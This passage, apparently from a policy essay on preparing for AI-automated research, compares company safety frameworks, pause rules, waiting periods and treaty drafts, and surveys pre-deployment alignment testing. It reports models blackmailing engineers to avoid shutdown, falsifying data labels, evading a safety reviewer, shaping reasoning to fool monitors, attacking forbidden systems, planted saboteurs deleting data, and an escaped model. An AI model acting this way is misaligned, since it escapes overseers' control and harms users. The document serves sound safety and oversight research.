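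| Plan | Trigger | Time bought | First actions | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman | Models begin to match people at all remote work | No fixed amount; a pause if safeguards aren't ready | Stay near the frontier; align the first AI researchers; draft safety cases | How to tell that the second chapter has begun |
| Hobbhahn | AI can replace a top researcher | At most three months | Keep reasoning readable; build monitors; secure the weights | How much risk to accept; what governments do |
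| Clymer | AI makes software research three times as fast | Almost none before the trigger; more than four months if companies agree to pause | Warn people; get ready to use AI for safety research; prepare security | When to slow down after the trigger |
| Greenblatt | The political will that exists | About ten years (A), one to three years (B), two to nine months (C), no set time (D) | A and B: invest heavily in safety; C: spend the company's lead on it; D: use the little compute available | Which plan the world will need |

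*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* objects that most published plans fail if any one of their conditions fails. Suppose a plan has three independent conditions, each with a 70% chance of holding. If the plan needs all three, it has a 34% chance of working. If it needs only one, it has a 97% chance. Hobbhahn's plan needs both secure weights and an AI that isn't successfully scheming, so it fails if either is missing.

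According to the post, Google's planning has a little breadth. Google DeepMind's technical plan, by Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), is first to stop a model from acquiring misaligned aims and then to limit the harm if it has them anyway. The 97% figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a model clever enough to fool an alignment test might fool the monitors too. Hobbhahn wants researchers to measure how independent the safeguards are, for example by checking whether monitors that read a model's output miss the same cases as probes of its internal activity.

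### What the companies' frameworks say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, comes closest to a plan for AI research automation. Apart from the doubled pace of progress that Cotra thinks has already occurred, Anthropic would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It plans to have several things in place:

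- ambitious, possibly unconventional projects to protect its models against the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
- regular alignment assessments that include attempts to fool the company's own audits
- public risk reports, which at least one outside expert reviews

Much of this resembles Hobbhahn's first layer. The difference is what happens if the measures aren't good enough. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. Since February 2026 it has committed to delay only in certain cases. One is when it has a clear lead over every competitor, which is roughly Greenblatt's Plan C. Another is when there is strong evidence that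 all its close competitors can show they have catastrophic risk under control, in which case Anthropic must match them. Neither case applies in a close race with one careless company, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, without committing to it.

The July revision also narrowed the threshold. Anthropic would not count it as met if AI tools were doing a large share of the research but the overall pace stayed constant because progress from other sources was slowing. It reasons that such a trend would probably continue and not accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but the company could already depend on AI systems for much of its safety research before the threshold is met, which is the situation Hobbhahn worries about. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures might be sensible, but it hasn't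 set any.

OpenAI's plan for automation is less developed. Its goals, stated in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, include building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". It is uncertain what keeping people in the loop would require. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that an international group of scientists had called for a ban on AI improving AI without explicit human approval, but that nobody had settled what meaningful approval was. For example, an engineer who clicks "accept" on a thousand changes a day has approved them in some sense, but that approval may not be meaningful.

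OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level in a dangerous capability, such as AI self-improvement, even if the company never plans to release the model. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that OpenAI never defines these safeguards, and that self-improvement was the only category that no outsider evaluated for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for research automation.

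OpenAI has more experience with pausing training than its documents suggest. On 7 August 2026 it decided that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its Astra model. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Staff reviewed the paused research jobs one at a time to decide which could resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. But they defined many of the security requirements only after the pause had begun. A company that had written the requirements and the order for restarting beforehand might have lost less time. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents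 before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which is close to what Bowman had asked for two years earlier.

### Four tests of a usable playbook

Most of these documents would help someone decide what to work on this year, but they would be less useful to an engineer handling an urgent problem. A playbook entry meant for urgent problems should pass four tests.

A checklist entry needs a named owner, either one person or one post, because several teams can each assume that another is dealing with the problem. It needs an observable trigger, so that two colleagues with the same data would agree whether it has happened. After OpenAI's model escaped in July, outside experts disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own Critical threshold; Fortune reported one view that crossing it might take an even more serious kind of flaw. The entry also needs a first action that someone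 can finish within a day, as crisis checklists in medicine have, and the date of its last revision. Anthropic changed its policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite, so staff using a printed copy from March could apply the wrong threshold.

In August, OpenAI published a rule for training and evaluation runs in which capable models use tools. Automated monitors watch these runs and send a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

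The rule does well on three of the tests. Staff can see whether an alert has gone out, although outsiders cannot. The first action is due within half an hour, and doubt leads to a pause, so nobody has to prove danger before stopping a run. The rule is dated 18 August 2026, and OpenAI has since improved the machinery for stopping models. By November it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), so deciding to stop a model may take up to fifty times as long as carrying out the decision.

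OpenAI's plan is weakest on who is responsible for the decision. OpenAI pages three teams but doesn't say publicly who decides if the research team thinks the alert is false and the security team disagrees. "Expected to pause" is also weaker than "must pause". Naming one duty officer, whose decision stands until a more senior person reverses it in writing, would fix both problems.

OpenAI's rule deals with a model that misbehaves, and no company has published anything as quick for a sudden acceleration of research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for its threshold, but the company's nearest deadline is 30 days, for publishing an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In the fast scenario with *r* = 1.5, the last two doublings of software take 27 days. Under an entry modelled on OpenAI's rule, the officer might have one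 day after two independent measures of progress cross their limits to move an agreed share of AI labour to safety work and tell the board.

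## Drafting policies and commitments before they are needed

A company can adopt its own playbook in a week, but laws and treaties need votes and signatures from people who pay little attention to the subject until a crisis. Those people then want a text within days, so they listen to anyone who already has a draft. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around."

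A policy drafted in advance and adopted in a crisis may be a bad one. The Patriot Act became US law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and several of its surveillance powers came from proposals that Congress had declined to pass in the 1990s. Drafting policies early at least gives critics time to find the faults.

### The "Break the Glass" memo

In 2007, as the US mortgage market deteriorated, the Treasury tried to get banks to solve part of the problem among themselves. The plan failed because it was complicated and the banks disagreed about pricing. According to a draft history published by Brookings (2018), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson realised he could do little by persuasion, without legal powers or public money. In February 2008 he asked his staff to work out options with the Federal Reserve.

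Two of Paulson's advisers, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote the resulting plan. In April they and Paulson showed it to Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, as Bank Director's *Break the Glass* recounts. The advisers named it after a fire alarm behind glass because it was for use only in an emergency.

Banks held large amounts of mortgage securities that they could sell only at ruinous prices. The memo mainly proposed that the Treasury buy up to $500 billion of them through auctions and hire private firms to manage them. Its three alternatives were to insure the securities against losses, refinance homeowners' mortgages on a large scale, or put money directly into banks in exchange for shares.

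The Treasury had no authority to do any of this, and Congress was unlikely to grant it before a disaster, so the plan sat unused for five months. Then the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and investors rushed to withdraw from money market funds. *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009) describes how this led the Treasury to ask Congress on 20 September for $700 billion to buy illiquid assets. The three-page request followed the memo's main proposal.

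Congress objected most to the powers it would be giving away. The Treasury's three-page proposal would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. On 29 September the House voted down a revised bill, and US shares fell by about 7% that day. The law that President Bush signed on 3 October was more than a hundred pages long, released the money in stages and created an inspector general and an oversight panel. Lawyers and members of Congress had to work out most of these provisions in two weeks.

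The method also changed, because auctions take time to design and the banks needed help quickly. The law allowed this change, since it let the Treasury buy almost any financial instrument if the secretary thought the purchase necessary for stability. Baily and Litan (2008) pointed out that the Treasury could therefore buy securities issued by the banks, which would strengthen them more directly. In mid-October the government announced that it would put $250 billion into financial institutions, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Paulson vs. Bank Execs* (2008). Swagel maintains that the Treasury had intended to buy the mortgage securities and changed course as the crisis deepened.

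The memo's preferred proposal went unused, and one of its alternatives became policy. This is a reason to draft several options and to seek legal powers broad enough to switch between them, although Congress found broad powers the hardest part to accept. How much time the memo saved is less clear. It is also a single famous case, and historians rarely write about emergency plans that were never used.

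### Company promises and the White House accord

The earliest drafts in AI came from the companies themselves. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met, such as tightening security if a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework of such commitments in September 2023. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic also promised to define each new level of danger before its models reached the one below, so that it would always have a plan for the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks over the following year.

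These promises are voluntary, and the company that makes them also enforces them. The AI Futures Project doubted in 2025 that a company would pause a lucrative product because of "an obscure PDF" from years earlier, and noted that Anthropic had already gone back on one of its original commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic went much further, rewriting its promise to pause so that it no longer covers a close race. The acceleration that METR later measured had begun about four months earlier, so Anthropic weakened the promise at roughly the time when keeping it might have started to require sacrifices. Anthropic could reply that a narrow promise it will keep is worth more than a broad one it would break. That is a reasonable defence, but it implies that competition limits how strong a company's promise can be.

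European law puts some outside pressure on companies to prepare. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of revenue. The AI Futures Project expects this leverage to shrink in the crunch period, when a company may earn more by using its best model for research than by selling it in Europe. But it thinks some of the preparation would last, because a company has no reason to throw away its risk analyses or disband a competent safety team.

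President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control on frontier models. The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, a second internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

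The accord creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The accord does at least give the companies a shared list of controls that Congress could copy into a bill. But if an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, none of the four layers requires the company to stop; the board committee has to make sure the controls are fixed.

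### Waiting periods

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify when to use them. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a more capable group with similar aims might do. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

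Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for a federal law. They cover risk assessments, testing by government or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier more generally. Under this proposal, the government could block a release, training run or internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused carelessly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with the points on state laws and liability.

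Amodei's proposed speed limit is a *waiting period*, a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to build stronger ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period on its own for each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to commercial pressure.

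A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *g* times as fast as the old one, and the company waits *d* days. In that time the old model does work that the new one would have done in *d*/*g* days, so the loss is:

delay per model = d × (1 − 1/g)

If each model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets research back 7 days and a 60-day wait sets it back 30. If each model speeds it up by only 20%, the delays are about 2 days and 10 days.

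Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop unilaterally, makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days, an offer he finds so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He acknowledges that this figure is generous to Anthropic, because he assumes no progress during the waits. If each model doubled the speed of research, six waits would gain 42 days.

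More detailed models give similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects 14-day waits to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For waits of 60 to 90 days, he expects delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their results are not fully independent. All these delays are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

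Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei considers this very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, since a measure can set back the company that takes it and still gain the world very little time.

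The better argument for the 14-day wait, and the reason Lifland values it, is that it creates a procedure that someone can lengthen later. Staff have to decide which models count, which research is off limits and how to keep a model out of that research. Once they have, the company can go from 14 days to 60 by changing a number. A fixed wait also has more effect as progress speeds up. In the earlier example with *r* = 1.5, the first doubling of software takes two months and the eighth takes 12 days. If each doubling needed a new model that doubled the speed of research, the seven days lost to a 14-day wait would lengthen the first doubling by about 12% and the eighth by almost 60%.

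The definitions are the weak point. Amodei's proposed rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release many small improvements internally without waiting. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule applies to every improvement.

### Why Amodei opposes a general pause

Häggström objects on moral grounds that Amodei recommends 60 days but won't adopt them without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

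Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a general pause is infeasible and would give up great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He no longer makes this argument against slowing down, since current models give researchers plenty to study.

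His argument about authoritarian states is strongest against a long pause by the US alone. The nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to an estimate in the treaty proposal discussed below. The US could therefore wait 60 days nationwide and still be ahead, at least the first time. If Anthropic waited alone, its nearest rivals would be American companies, which may be closer behind. That makes its reluctance easier to understand, but it doesn't explain why 14 days is the right compromise.

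Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If a year or two of careful work is enough, domestic rules might provide that time. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, far longer than the US lead, so his plan depends on an international agreement.

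### Agreements between governments

The most complete draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a full treaty text and commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in it that such measures must be ready when world leaders take an interest. Under the treaty, the US and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council.

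The treaty sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴, which is above the legal limit. To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms.

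That last restriction is the hardest to verify, and the limits depend on it. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what took 3 × 10²⁴ a year earlier, not far short of what DeepSeek-R1 used. The parties can change the thresholds, but each year of delay makes the draft's numbers more lenient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the US lead.

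Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal would require less at first. In his team's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI research continues at roughly its historic pace, so superintelligence arrives around 2040. As he explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the US and China would prohibit rapid, AI-driven intelligence explosions and publish what happens in their research data centres. Companies in several countries would be allowed to catch up. Each government would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check on everyone else. Since about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, he thinks the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

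Kokotajlo's most unusual idea is that, if the deal collapses, either side should be able to destroy whatever the other has built since signing it. Otherwise, because the world would keep building chips in the meantime, a new race might start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or they could put the data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either government seems unlikely to agree to this on short notice. His team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

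Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. If he is right, the first text needed is a domestic law, and Amodei's principles are closer to that than either international plan is.

| Draft | Trigger | Duty | Who enforces it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | A model reaches a dangerous capability | Add safeguards; in some cases delay | The company; in Europe, partly the EU | Protection against later weakening |
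| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Governments sign; then the size of a training run | Stop large runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the US and China | Political will; limits that keep up with algorithms |
| Kokotajlo's deal | A US president decides to seek it | Ban rapid intelligence explosions; publish research | Each government, with mutual verification | Working verification equipment; trust in the kill switches |
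| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | The US government supports pacing tools | Nobody | When and how to use the tools |
| Amodei's principles | Training or internal use of a new frontier model | Assess risks, submit to tests, wait 60–90 days | A federal agency | Precise definitions; a bill |
| Anthropic's trial | A new model advances the frontier | Keep it out of capabilities research for 14 days | Anthropic | A condition for lengthening the wait |
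| White House accord | Training or deploying frontier models | Four layers of controls and audits | The companies' boards | Penalties; a duty to stop |

### Committing before the winners are known

The AI Futures Project argues that companies should commit early because they are still behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a "veil of ignorance". People who don't yet know their own position have a reason to choose rules that are fair to everyone. A company that may be first or third when AI automates its research can see the value of a rule that makes the leader wait. Once it knows it is first, it would lose money and perhaps its lead by following the rule.

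By late 2026, AI companies could already tell fairly well who would benefit from a given rule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Anthropic's Dario Amodei set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slowdown. A rule that slows everyone equally can protect whoever is ahead. Karpf also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, though they had less reason to preserve the current ranking. But no rule existed yet, so their support didn't commit them to anything.

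Tying duties to future events can preserve some of the uncertainty about whom they will affect. Nobody knows which company will be the first to replace its best researchers with AI, so all of them might accept a long waiting period that starts only when that happens. Companies could also make their promises harder to weaken. A framework might let stricter rules take effect at once but require 90 days' public notice for looser ones. In an eight-month crunch period, this would prevent a company from dropping a commitment in the week it became burdensome. A company could still delete the notice rule itself, so the rule would be safer in a law or in contracts with investors.

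The next step toward a law is to turn Amodei's principles into a bill. The Treasury had not done this with its own plan by the time Lehman failed. Someone has to define a frontier model, say when its training ends, and decide whether using it to fix a bug in training software counts as improving its successor. Anthropic's staff will have to answer such questions during the 14-day trial anyway. If the company published the disputed cases and how it decided them, congressional lawyers could use them to start drafting the bill.

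## Alignment experiments ready to run on a new model

A company has little time to study a newly trained model before its own engineers start to rely on it. Anthropic's trial waiting period, for example, lasts only 14 days. A team that began designing experiments on the first day would spend much of that time writing and repairing code. If it had tests, comparison data and stopping rules ready, it could spend nearly all of the time studying the model.

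### Why some experiments have to wait

Researchers can develop most tests on older models, but the results may not hold for a new one. For example, monitors that read a model's written reasoning are less trustworthy if the model can shape that reasoning at will. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, found that with reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 could do this on instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Tests on GPT-5.5 alone would have given researchers little reason to worry. Testing an alignment method on an older model also can't establish whether it still works on a stronger one.

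The first days matter most because the new model has not yet done much work, so there is almost nothing to undo if testers find that it is misaligned. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess new models. A misaligned model could damage its successor through any of these jobs. If testers find the problem only after a month of use, staff have to recheck everything the model has written.

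A few days of testing can be enough to change a company's plans. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August decision about Astra's hacking ability came after only a few days of internal tests.

### Predictions and thresholds

Before each experiment, the team can write a one-page record of the question, the measurement, each researcher's prediction, the threshold, and what they will do if the model crosses it. For example, the question might be whether a new model tries to get around an automated safety reviewer that has just refused it permission. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, so researchers might have predicted 1–5% for its successor, Astra, but Astra never did it. A surprising zero needs as much checking as a surprising 20%, because the model may have improved, but it may also have recognised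 the test, or the test may have broken. Without a written prediction, researchers can easily accept a good result without checking it.

There is some evidence from medicine that writing down a study's main outcome in advance changes its conclusions. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, all of which had registered their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

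Setting thresholds requires some statistics. OpenAI grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and Sol. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 and Astra received 34. Neither received any at level 4.

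If the rule for the next comparison were "no more flags than the predecessor", an equally well-behaved model would fail about half the time by chance. If the predecessor had 73 flags, a limit of 97 would reduce that to roughly 2%, but a model that was really a third worse would then pass about half the time. Only running more tasks can reduce both error rates together. The team should choose the limit before it sees the results, because afterwards everyone will know which limits let the model pass. A confirmed level-4 case should stop deployment regardless of the average.

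### Versions, old models and checkpoints

Scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. The absolute score on Anthropic's automated audit, for instance, depends on an arbitrary mix of prompts, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares the model with earlier ones. Overall, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In a July system card, Anthropic had also judged a new model's alignment risk by comparing it with an earlier, more capable model.

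Such comparisons work only if the test stays the same. A *versioned* test suite has a version number and fixes the prompts, settings and AI model that grades the answers. When researchers improve the suite, they rerun the old models on the new version. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, datasets and graders have changed. When it updated some alignment tests in September, it added Astra's results on the new versions to the card. Old models also have to stay available to testers. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to go back to GPT-5.5 for some comparisons.

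*Checkpoints*, saved copies of a model from partway through training, help researchers find where a problem came from. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that several problems surfaced this way. If checkpoints divide a training run into 32 stretches, five tests are enough to find the stretch where a failure appeared, since each test halves the possibilities. This works only if the failure persisted after it appeared and somebody kept the checkpoints.

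### Enough runs to see rare behaviour

Apollo's test of Astra also shows why testers need reserved compute. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task and counted how often it falsified data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 (0.17%). With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing Astra falsify labels even once.

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. To bring that chance down to 5%, *pn* has to be about 3:

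runs needed ≈ 3 / p

Testers need about 1,800 runs to have a good chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at Astra's rate, and 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000 runs. By the same formula, zero failures in 500 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a week could fail thousands of times a week.

### Planting flaws to check the audit

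An audit that finds nothing may have missed something. One way to test an auditing method is to train a model with a known flaw and see whether auditors find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then asked four teams to find the goal. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed.

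Treutlein and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a real pre-deployment audit. They trained three saboteurs from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models sometimes deleted data or broke code when they worked for Anthropic, but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. Two harmless models served as controls. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

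Bowman identified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. On its own, the automated auditor would have caught only one of the three saboteurs, although it had flagged incriminating transcripts from all of them. The auditor lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. In a hypothetical case where 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the average rises only to 2.04. Bowman succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

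The result is encouraging about saboteurs that haven't been trained to hide what they are doing, though one expert in one game is a small sample. The controls also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5 instead, the automated scores alone would have exposed all three. An audit's sensitivity therefore depends on how erratic the new model is, which is a reason to plant flaws in copies of that model. The training data for this can be ready months ahead.

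Until a new model arrives, researchers can use existing flawed models to choose their tools. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, and an open copy of the model from its 2025 auditing game.

### What automated auditors can do

Anthropic points out that good tests take a long time to build and can quickly become useless because they leak into training data or models outgrow them. Its two open-source tools, Petri and Bloom, speed up the work. Petri searches broadly, starting from short instructions that researchers write. It simulates an environment, runs the model in it and picks out the most interesting transcripts. One AI model acts as the auditor and another scores the results. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with results for 14 models on 111 instructions, which elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse.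 Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Bloom generates scenarios to test for a behaviour that researchers have already chosen, and estimates how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) found that the tool's scores agreed strongly with human labels and reliably separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. The paper reports results for four behaviours on 16 models. A team might use Petri on day 1 to find a problem, then Bloom on day 3 to measure it.

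Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives older figures for how well AI auditors work alone. One of the three agents it tested investigated the model from the 2025 game and found the model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If the copies had failed independently and the pooling step had always recognised a correct answer, four copies would have been enough to reach 43%. Since many copies did no better than that, either they shared blind spots or the pooling step lost some correct answers.

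The second agent built tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third, developed for the Claude 4 assessment, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to review a large number of transcripts. These results date from July 2025 and current models are much stronger, so a company should repeat these tests on its current auditors before relying on them. The timetable also has to include time for people to read transcripts, which may still be the bottleneck.

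### When a good score doesn't carry over

Kutasov and colleagues show how a company can improve a test score without fixing much. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three such scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time.

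Training the model first on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (word fragments) reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5.

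Another dataset, with only 3 million tokens, contains conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Though these conversations looked little like the tests, training on them reduced the rate as much as the 85 million tokens had, and the resulting model did best on the separate audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

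Training on a test can thus mislead an auditor, because it removes the bad behavior that the test detects but leaves most of the problem. A company needs some tests that its training staff never see, and a record of which tests resemble the training data. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about larger ones. The advice dataset is small enough to keep ready, so a team could repeat the comparison on each new model.

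OpenAI took some of these precautions with Astra. It built two of its tests after training had finished. It also designed a test around its July escape. This test set hacking problems that were extremely hard or impossible, with a tempting shortcut that involved attacking a forbidden system. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked that system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating in general during training but says it had not built training exercises for this test.

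The UK's AI Security Institute then wrote its own test, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident during a hacking exercise. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's good behaviour on OpenAI's shortcut test carried over only partly to this similar situation.

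*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as a sign of "whack-a-mole" training that fixes one tested behaviour after another. The post argues in part that mild misbehaviour was about as common in Astra as in Sol, but OpenAI's current figures show mild flags on 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. The institute's result is better evidence for the post's view, although Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated.

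### Three days for outside testers

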